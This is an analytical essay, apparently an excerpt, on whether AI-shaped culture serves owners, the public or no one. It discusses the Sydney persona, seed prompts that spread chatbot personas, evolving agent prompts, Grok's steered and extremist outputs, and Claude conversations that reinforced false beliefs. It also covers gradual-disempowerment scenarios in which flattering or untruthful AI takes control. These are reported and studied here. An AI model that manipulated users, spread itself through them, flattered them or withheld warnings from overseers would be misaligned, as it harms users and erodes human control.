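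Sydney is the best-known candidate outside the laboratory for a piece of culture that suits AI systems. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave volatile, manipulative or hostile replies. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B readily behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They see Sydney as an early example of a cultural strain that persists partly because machines can easily reproduce it, though they say it has done little harm.

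Sahoo goes further and calls the Sydney persona a strain "propagated not by humans but by the AI training loop itself." This is hard to accept, because users coaxed the persona out of the chatbot and shared the results because they found them funny or alarming. A model's ability to play Sydney on request is weak evidence for the claim, since it can also play Hamlet, a character human audiences have kept popular. A better test would be to train two models on the same data, but with every mention of Sydney removed from one set, and compare how often each model shows the behaviour unprompted. Companies also now usually adjust their public models to prevent the behaviour, so people are still selecting against Sydney.

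In her 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described people who had long conversations with chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, and came to believe they had awakened a persona. These personas often wrote mystical texts about spirals. Some users posted prompts, known as "seeds", meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. If the seeds work, a persona can spread by persuading its users to post them, even if those users neglect their jobs and families.

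But the evidence consists mainly of posts by people who chose to publish them, so it doesn't show how common the personas are or how often a seed works on a stranger's chatbot. Some users may have been role-playing. The personas also still depended on people to paste the prompts and pay for the subscriptions, so they resemble a chain letter more than a culture that AI systems keep going among themselves.

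People may have prompted much of the apparent AI culture on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents had founded a religion about crustaceans and posted manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people had influenced the agents. The software behind most agents runs them at regular intervals, so Li treated regular posting as a sign that an agent was acting on its own and irregular posting as a sign that a person was intervening. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

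Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, since a technical fault can also make an agent post irregularly. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were closely managing those accounts.

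*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on the forum Moltbook for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from the personalities their owners had given them. Upvotes could have acted as a selection pressure. But if people controlled many of the accounts, some of those upvotes reflected human approval.

### Who pays for the copying

One recent experiment includes selection, inheritance and a comparison group without selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. When an agent ran out of money, the program replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. The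 researchers did not tell the agents, or the model that reworded the prompts, how the market paid.

Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, they paid one unit for each token (roughly a short word or part of a word) they wrote and nothing for mistakes. Agents there used about 309 tokens per problem at first, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors' descendants had prompts with lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and their accuracy fell to 10% because the model does arithmetic badly when it can't write out its working.

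When the program instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but rewording alone may have improved the prompts somewhat, so selection may explain only part of the rise to 94%. Selection is a much more convincing explanation for the collapse to 10%, because accuracy rose when removal was random.

In the cheap market, Pilgrim and colleagues set a price on length. Accuracy fell too, though no one wanted wrong answers, because length and accuracy were linked in the model. Something similar could happen to culture if platforms paid for cheap videos that hold attention and those videos happened to leave viewers lonelier. But the same process produced excellent arithmetic when the market paid for it, so evolution among AI agents isn't harmful in itself.

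In a dispute over whether AI could evolve dangerously, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argued that today's systems are domesticated rather than feral. People decide which models to keep, as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and this usually makes both more useful to people. But breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also gave them narrow airways, which make it hard to breathe. Domestication protects people only from harms that the person choosing notices and cares about.

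The main gap in the simulated market is that it has no real customers. A person who got the right answer one time in ten would take her money elsewhere, but the program kept paying 100 units for every answer. The other experiments have the same gap. El and Zou's simulated shoppers had no budgets, and the models in the transmission chains and naming games had no audience that could get bored and leave.

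This also matters for the two-variant model, because AI systems need chips and electricity to copy anything, and those cost money. At present that money comes from people who want something in return, so they may be able to hold harmful variants back by refusing to pay. Variant B could still spread if AI systems earned enough to pay for their own copying, or if someone kept paying without looking at the results, like the dead man whose standing order kept his horoscopes online.

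## Whether owners could lose control of the culture they pay for

If AI systems one day did nearly all the work, few people would earn wages, and the owners of firms, land and machines would have most of the money to pay for culture. The culture they paid for would probably serve them, roughly as Adorno and Horkheimer thought, as long as they could still choose it, but it might serve nobody if they couldn't.

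Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, and Jan Kulveit have argued about this directly. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, published rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and Kulveit answered in the comments. Davidson agrees that the need for human labour kept culture within limits that kept people alive and productive, and that those limits could disappear. He also thinks that most people might well lose their influence. But he doubts that everyone would, for four reasons:

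1. People will keep owning capital, so they will keep receiving most of the income.
2. People with money will decide which culture is in demand.
3. The leaders of the main states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate.
4. Truthful AI systems will warn those leaders before they lose control.

Davidson expects a small group of people to end up with most of the power unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning roughly that they don't pursue what people want from them. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if researchers solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no calculation for the figure. If he is right and the chance of extreme concentration is, say, 20%, the chance of everyone losing power in this way is 2%, which is still a lot for something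 that might be permanent.

### Who would own the new wealth

Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, firms can quickly build more chips and run more copies, so competition might push an AI system's pay down to the cost of running it and leave it nothing to save. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could take more than half of it in tax.

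One commenter doubted that competition would keep AI systems poor, because some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, invest the surplus and become hard to dislodge. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he thought they might come close.

Kulveit objected that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since every property right already depends on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that someone who loses her savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That is a real danger for people who would newly depend on capital or on the state. But the dispute is about whether billionaires would lose control, and the danger changes little for them because they already live on capital.

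Kulveit also pointed to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) that compares today's owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics and had the money to build factories, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. David Duvenaud also drew this comparison and told Wiblin that the English aristocracy could see what was happening but mostly didn't share in the new wealth.

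Millidge's explanation starts with a change in what counted as capital. Land had been the main source of wealth, but factories, canals and railways offered much higher returns. New firms got most of the growth, and investors couldn't buy a small piece of everything, just as nobody today can buy a share of every Silicon Valley start-up.

Landowners also didn't know how much to charge factory owners. If everyone knows that a field yields 100 bushels and that a farmer's family needs 60 to live, the landlord can charge 40 and leave the farmer with nothing to save. A factory owner might make £500 a year from the same field, but if the landlord doesn't know this and asks for £50, the factory owner keeps £450. Millidge expects independent AI agents to accumulate money in a similar way, because people won't understand the agents' new businesses well enough to claim all the earnings.

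He argues that even a small leak would eventually take most of the economy out of the original owners' hands. If they start with all of it and lose a fixed part of their share in each round of investment, the arithmetic is:

| Part of their share lost per round | Share left after 10 rounds | Rounds until they own half or less | Growth per round that keeps them as rich as before |
|---|---|---|---|
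| 1% | 90% | 69 | 1% |
| 10% | 35% | 7 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 | 100% |

An owner's share of the economy can shrink while his wealth grows. If the economy grows by 10% each round and the owners lose 1% of their share each round, they will be about 360 times richer by the time their share has halved. Millidge likewise expects people to live much better while their part of the economy shrinks towards zero. They would have lost most of their power, but they would still be beneficiaries compared with their past.

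The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect because the industrialists who overtook them were also people. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how badly the aristocrats did. One said their heirs are still very rich on average, and another said only a tiny part of the old landowning class can still live off its land. Either way, new human owners replaced old ones, which fits Davidson's conclusion at least as well as Kulveit's.

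AI systems could play the industrialists' part only if they kept what they earned. Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build such independent agents instead of obedient ones, though he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or gradual increases in autonomy. A commenter added that strongly aligned AI would stop wealth from passing from owners to AI systems, as if aristocrats with a tenth of the capital had also had a tenth of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

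Good AI advisers might even freeze the distribution of wealth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the view that if everyone has equally good advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will never end. But people can't all buy the same investments. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI, while an American can't do so through a retirement account. When a commenter cited similar restrictions as an objection to Davidson's argument, Davidson thought they favoured the people who are allowed to invest. That seems right, since the same rules would probably shut out most AI systems too.

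### Whether money controls taste

AI systems may come to make nearly all culture, but Davidson thinks people with money will still decide what sells. He considers an ideology that calls for human extinction. In the past, a group that acted on it would have died out or fallen behind its rivals. Once AI does the work, the ideology could persist anyway, but he expects few people to pay for it, because humans have strong instincts against dying.

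He accepts that AI might exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects the victims to visibly do badly and lose status, while other people, including later generations, copy those who flourish. He doesn't claim this would always be enough.

This correction would be weaker in the economy Davidson describes. Today, a man who watches videos until four every morning may lose his job, and his neighbours can see why. If he lived on capital that an AI adviser managed, he would get the same return as a neighbour who slept well. He might still look tired and lonely, and people might decide not to live like him, but he would no longer lose money, or the influence it buys, because of his habits.

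Kulveit's main objection is that demand isn't fixed. He says economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely forms them: "culture is what the consumers are made of." If AI systems make most of the culture, they will shape what buyers want. As an example, he says Elon Musk is influenced by anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who live mainly on what they earn from their posts, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich. He offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible that rich people pick up ideas from poorer ones.

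Davidson replied that ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence. An idea that left Musk constantly addicted to his phone, he argued, wouldn't do well in cultural selection. He also said that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, so people will still control what shapes their preferences.

But owning one source of culture doesn't give anyone control over the rest. If a hundred owners each have an equally productive AI studio and watch a bit of everything, each controls only 1% of what he sees, and the other 99% shapes his tastes too. The commenter who answered for Kulveit asked why people already produce clickbait. The obvious answer is that producers make money from clickbait that other people read. Owners could therefore fall into a trap like that of the two platforms, except that they would be spoiling one another's tastes.

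Davidson's reply works better for an owner who is willing to pay for something different. A rich man can have an AI system choose only films that he will be glad to have seen. He may not want to, just as some rich people today neither read good books nor lock away their phones, though they can afford to do both. Whether he will is an empirical question, and it depends on how far the surrounding culture has already changed him.

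Another commenter argued that people who want humans to stay in charge might need very little money to be heard. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because he was far wittier than the few humorists who sided with the aristocrats. AI could make witty material cheap to produce. If groups favouring human control paid for 1% of AI-made content and groups favouring AI control paid for 99%, both might produce material about as engaging as material can be, and people would then choose the message they preferred.

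The argument depends on people preferring the pro-human message and coming across it. Kulveit thinks culture can change that preference. If a feed picks at random from everything available, someone who watches 100 clips a night will see about one from the pro-human groups. They may see none if the feed favours whatever AI systems tend to copy. A small share would be enough only if people searched for the message themselves or used software that looked for what they would prefer.

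### Control in name only

Kulveit doubts that formal power will keep bringing real power. In the thirteenth century, he says, the king had a lot of say over English customs duties and could spend the proceeds. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects them today, but the king has almost no say in what it charges or where the money goes. AI systems could similarly collect income in people's names while those people have little say in how it is used.

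A commenter replied that kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed after doing the same, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. After that, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The commenter thought the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries and bloodless surrender in others, which is closer to the usual fear of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

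The commenter seems right about how kings lost control. Kulveit's example still shows that a title can outlast its power by centuries, but it is a poor model for a world in which no human benefits. Ministers and members of Parliament took over the king's powers, and the king kept his palaces. Duvenaud told Wiblin that kings ended up "capturing only a very small surplus", but a very small part of a rich country's surplus is plenty for one family. Owners who lost power as British kings did would no longer control culture, but they could still gain from it.

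Millidge argues that shareholders already have little control over managers, who know the business better and follow it more closely. He expects AI managers to reduce that control further, because they would be smarter and faster and could coordinate more easily. But a shareholder who has no idea what her company does can still collect a dividend. She is worse off only if the company stops paying her, or if it does something that harms her more than the dividend benefits her, such as damaging the culture her children grow up in.

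Kulveit also expects the AI systems inside a large organisation to serve the organisation itself. He thinks its nominal head is often more like its servant. If the US government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country will become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

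Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI systems' goals. He also asked why AI systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people.

An invented case suggests that owners could lose control of the culture they pay for even if they can still overrule the AI system that plans it. A public broadcaster receives a grant that depends on the size of its audience, and an AI system plans its programmes. A new director wants to drop a quiz that keeps people up at night. The AI system tells her, truthfully, that the broadcaster would lose a tenth of its audience and a tenth of its grant, and that her predecessor lost his job over a smaller cut. She keeps the quiz. The AI system has obeyed every instruction, but she could have overruled it only by risking her job.

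A controlling owner is in a stronger position. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't dismiss him for accepting lower profits. Kulveit's argument is therefore more convincing for ministries and companies with many small shareholders than for a company that one person controls.

### Whether leaders would be warned and could agree

Even a controlling owner might follow his rivals into a race that harms them all. Davidson thinks the leaders could avoid this, because only dozens of people control the leading states and companies, and they will deal with each other repeatedly. With the earnings assumed for Gamma and Delta, an owner who breaks an agreement gains $2 million in the first year but loses $4 million in each later year if his rival retaliates. Keeping the agreement pays if he values a dollar next year at no less than a third of a dollar now, and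 if each owner can see what the other is doing.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the leaders would also have to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating, and that there is usually no clearly correct way to do so. The co-author also described a bargain that a leader might willingly accept, in which he would be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI would take over everything he had and "do as it pleases". If enough leaders accepted, others might have to do the same to keep up. Even on this account, culture could benefit these leaders for a century before it had no human beneficiaries.

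Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI assistants that would tell them where they were heading. A commenter asked why today's leaders, then, so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson granted that advisers might not warn leaders enough about a future much worse than it could have been, though he thought this less plausible if everyone was going to die. Advisers might, for example, overlook people's loss of influence in Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome, where human art still flourishes.

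Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the opposing case. This scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several blocs of countries with their own AI, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI systems for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they serve people imperfectly, and people who use them get ahead of those who don't. People then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems should inherit the world, and others say they don't care what happens in twenty years. Most customers prefer assistants that play down the danger, so companies sell those. People who see the danger use AI less and start fewer companies, and they become a shrinking minority.

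By this point, hundreds of people would have to agree to stop, and many of them distrust each other too much to make a deal. Their AI systems can't check whether another country's AI would keep a promise either, because they would have to inspect all its training data and code, and the other country won't allow that for fear of leaks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give him a tiny benefit and take more than 99% of the value for their own purposes.

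Davidson found the story coherent but thought it unlikely that beliefs would change so much. He said culture often changes radically because an older generation dies, which he didn't expect to happen in this future. A commenter replied that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die.

Davidson then tried to tell a similar story in which researchers had solved alignment. Companies could build truthful AI, but they don't, because customers like flattery and truthful systems make the companies look bad. The companies won't admit this even internally, so their own staff and owners end up without honest advice. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubted the danger was large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want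 truthful systems for their own use.

In both stories, culture changes what people are willing to hear, and being rich doesn't protect them. Davidson conceded part of this in the comments, agreeing that culture could shift towards handing power to AI even if people kept their economic power. That weakens his original argument that people who stayed rich would probably also keep control of culture.

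### Resistance from everyone else

Most people are neither owners nor leaders, but they might still resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. He thinks they treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI.

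People can also act on what they expect. Parents who heard that AI companions might replace their children's friends could persuade a school to ban the companions before this happened to any of its pupils. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Predicting disempowerment might therefore help prevent it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

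This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back, but the examples also show how much the success of resistance depends on bargaining power. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the mills kept their machines. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs costs an employer nothing. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would stop a revolution. People without jobs could still resist as voters and customers, as long as governments needed their votes and companies needed their money.

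Owners could also lose control through a revolt. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. If the second group won, they might take control of culture from the owners and give it to other people. He doesn't claim to know how such a conflict would end. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

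### What counts as aligned AI

Kulveit began his reply by asking for a clearer definition of "misalignment". He thinks people could lose power to aligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He agrees that people could lose power only to misaligned AI if "aligned" means that a system carries out what humanity would want on ideal reflection.

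Suppose a rich investor, Ines, has an AI assistant that chooses her entertainment. It gives her what she asks for and never lies to her. Over ten years, the stories around her become more compulsive, her tastes change to match, and the assistant adapts to her new tastes. The assistant is aligned throughout by Kulveit's ordinary definition. It isn't by the demanding one, because Ines would have asked for something else if she had thought carefully about what she was becoming. Someone using the demanding definition would say that misaligned AI harmed her, while someone using the ordinary one would blame culture, even if they agreed about everything that happened.

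Part of the disagreement would remain even with a shared definition of alignment. Davidson replied that he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI were aligned even in the ordinary sense. Kulveit's co-author thought the larger problem might be performance. If safe AI performed much worse than unsafe AI, competition could keep companies from using it, and the world would have misaligned AI even though researchers knew how to align it.

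Davidson also doubts AI would stay half-aligned for long. Millions of AIs could research alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed, and he thinks they would either solve most of the problem or be so misaligned that they made little progress. This assumes that somebody sets them to work on it and that customers want the result. In his strongest version of the opposing case, society spends less and less of its effort on such research.

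Davidson's four premises are mostly empirical. Whether AI systems can own what they earn will depend partly on laws that governments haven't written yet. Researchers can begin to study whether money protects people's tastes, and whether rivals can keep agreements, by looking at today's owners and companies. The premise about truthful AI also depends on what "truthful" means. Ines's assistant would have told her that her tastes were getting worse if she had asked. To warn her in time, it would have had to raise the subject itself, and she might then have replaced it with an assistant that didn't.

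## Who gains from AI-shaped culture today

Davidson expects the owners of capital to keep collecting most of the income as AI takes over the work. Today's company accounts show who has earned money from AI-shaped culture, but they can't be used to test that forecast. The audience's gains are harder to measure because no company has to publish them.

### What platforms earn from ranking

The largest sums come from AI systems that choose what people see, including content that people made. Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. It showed 12% more advertisements than in 2024 and charged 9% more for each, which together raised its advertising revenue by 22%. Meta doesn't report in its accounts how much of the rise came from AI.

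Meta's managers credit AI with some of the company's commercial success. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendation systems had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in a single quarter. He also said that a new AI model for choosing advertisements had led to about 5% more conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other actions that advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Meta has an incentive to give investors favorable ones.

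Even if the figures are right, they roughly measure Meta's marginal benefit. Some of the extra minutes may have come from TikTok and YouTube, which are improving their own recommendations. If all three improve equally, those gains cancel out, and each company still has to pay for its chips. But other minutes presumably come from sleep, television or time with friends, and all the platforms can gain those at once.

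Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so its shareholders are almost certainly better off than they would be without its feeds. This supports the view that AI-shaped culture serves owners. The public doesn't necessarily lose, since a camper may be glad to see an advertisement for a good tent.

### What owners can make a model say

Owners may want influence as well as money. Adorno and Horkheimer thought the culture industry taught people to accept the existing order, and a chatbot could do that more directly than a film.

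In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of popular language models to describe prominent political figures in all six official UN languages, then compared how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied with the part of the world a model came from and the language it answered in. American models differed from one another on progressive values, roughly as their reputations would suggest. Chinese models made for domestic users differed from those made for users abroad.

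Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview, but this needn't mean any owner asked for it. A model that learns mostly from Chinese text will pick up opinions common in that text. Governments can also influence models. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so its rulers may get some of the benefit.

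The evidence of deliberate steering is better for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it said misinformation was. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, which Musk often talks about. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok and reported that, by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them.

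Other changes had results that xAI says it didn't intend. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained that for 16 hours Grok had followed old instructions to speak bluntly, without fear of giving offence, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. This meant that extremist users were partly steering it. In November Grok told people that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Many people mocked Musk, who said that users had manipulated Grok into saying it.

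An owner can apparently change a model's opinions within days, but can't foresee all the other effects of the change. If Musk wants more people to hear the views Grok now gives, its shift to the right serves him. Grok's Hitler posts may have pleased some extremists, but they served Musk badly because they embarrassed his company.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Feeds that rank by engagement favour posts that people are likely to click, like or answer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's users wanted the posts this kind of ranking showed them. They recruited about 800 users in early 2023, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person with the latest posts from the accounts that person followed, and asked the users about both.

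The algorithm showed people more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. About 62% of the political posts it picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users said the hostile posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts, so the ranking served them a little outside politics.

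Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. A user might enjoy such a feed and understand her neighbours less, so stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of benefit. Still, she can at least state her preferences calmly, whereas clicks show only what caught her attention.

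It is unclear how much Twitter's owner gained from the angry posts. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half since he bought the company, though advertisers had many reasons to leave. If a calmer feed would have kept as many users and advertisers, the ranking of political posts would be an example of the weak claim, that people could coordinate on an alternative that helps some and harms nobody. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't test whether users would spend less time on a calmer Twitter. Like the TikTok and Instagram experiment, it shows only that people may keep using something they would like to change.

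### Conversations that leave people worse off

Twitter's ranking chose among posts that people had mostly written. A chatbot writes its own half of a conversation and adapts it to one person, so it could affect that person's beliefs more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

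They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less able to live by his own values:

- Claude could give him a false picture of reality, for example by confirming that the police are following him.
- He could hand over his moral judgments, for example by asking whether his girlfriend is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- He could hand over personal decisions, for example by sending her a break-up message that Claude wrote.

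A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, because the researchers did not want to read private conversations themselves.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of a false picture of reality, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

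These are mostly risks, since a conversation seldom shows what the user did afterwards. The researchers also counted signs of actual harm. Of 1.5 million conversations, there were about 720 (0.048%) in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) in which the user had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

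The true rates could be higher than reported, because a person who regrets a message may never go back and tell Claude. Mistakes by the rating model could also have made the reported rates wrong. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a model could rate every moderate case as severe and still meet it. The results also may not apply to other chatbots.

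In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average where people seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted moral judgments that didn't fit them, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.

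Companies use people's ratings to train chatbots, which could create cultural selection for what harms the audience. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and helps to train the chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was harmful. The preference model therefore didn't push Claude towards harmful answers, but it gave little protection against them.

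In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Most of these 1.5 million conversations support the answer that AI-shaped culture serves the public, since around 40% were about software and few of the rest looked dangerous. But a man who pays for Claude and comes to believe that his family is spying on him is worse off by almost any standard, even if he gives the conversation a thumbs-up. Anthropic may still gain from his subscription. It also has reasons to avoid such cases, such as the risk of lawsuits and a bad reputation, but these risks arise only if somebody finds out about the harm.

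### Who earns money from mass-produced videos and images

In November 2025 Kapwing looked at the most popular YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and classed 278 as entirely AI slop. Those channels had 63 billion views in total. Kapwing estimated that they earned about $117 million a year, an average of roughly $420,000 each, and that the top earner, an Indian channel about a monkey, made about $4.25 million. It based these estimates on views and typical advertising rates, so they may be far off, and YouTube may not pay some of the channels at all.

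YouTube gains along with the makers. It normally keeps 45% of the advertising money from a long video and 55% of the money allotted to Shorts, its short videos. Facebook has paid makers of AI images more directly, through bonuses for popular posts. In 2024 the news site 404 Media traced many of the strangest images to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who were receiving these bonuses. They had learned the trade from YouTube tutorials and guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

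The sellers of such guides can profit even if their customers don't. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $30 for a guide to making AI videos, and 20 of them earn $1,000 each while the rest earn nothing. The seller takes in $30,000. The customers lose $10,000 as a group, and 980 of them are worse off, even before counting their time. The companies that sell the video software gain from all of the customers.

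Mass-produced videos support the view that culture serves owners, though some of these owners are far from rich. A student in Hanoi who runs forty Facebook pages controls a small part of how culture is made but, unlike a studio head, could lose his income if Facebook changed one rule. YouTube and Facebook announced tighter rules on mass-produced or copied material in July 2025. The videos give viewers some amusement but give nothing to the illustrators and animators whose work they displace.

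### AI-made songs and listeners that don't exist

AI-made music looks more like a culture without people, because software often plays it as well as making it. The French streaming service Deezer has labelled fully AI-made songs since 2025, using its own detection software. VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions*, CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) and The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new uploads* give Deezer's figures at different dates. The last column below follows from the other two:

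| Date | Fully AI-made songs uploaded a day | Share of uploads | All other songs uploaded a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

By July 2026, more than half of uploads were AI-made, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer*. The number of other uploads hardly changed between June 2025 and April 2026, so the AI-made songs added to them rather than replacing them. Similarly, in the two-variant model, the variant that people preferred could lose its majority without falling in number.

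Few people seem to listen to the AI-made songs uploaded to Deezer. The Decoder reports that these songs get only 1–3% of streams on the service, and that Deezer judges 85% of those streams to be fraudulent, meaning that bots play the songs to collect royalties. If so, people listening to fully AI-made songs account for at most about 0.45% of all streams. Deezer helps keep that share low by leaving these songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists.

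Streams of AI-made songs are much more likely to be fraudulent than other streams. Their fraud rate was 85%, while Deezer judged only 8% of all streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, according to CelebrityAccess. Most of the fraud still used other songs, because AI-made songs drew just 3% of streams, and 85% of that is about 2.6% of all streams, roughly a third of the fraudulent total. In March 2024 a Danish court sent a man to prison for using bots to play just 689 tracks, Music Business Worldwide reports.

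Bots can stream songs to earn money for a person, as they did in the American case of Michael Smith. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) describes how Smith, a musician, ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024. He opened thousands of streaming accounts under false names and had software play his songs on them around the clock. A streaming service will notice if one unknown song suddenly gets millions of plays, so he needed many songs with a few plays each. His own catalogue was too small, and from about 2018 the chief executive of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week.

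In April 2023 Smith's songs had 81 million streams on YouTube Music's family plans, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million. If he spread those streams over 200,000 songs, each would have had about 400 plays that month, or 13 a day, which would look like a minor artist with a few loyal fans. According to Neumeister (2024), he boasted in an email of four billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out to about a third of a cent per stream.

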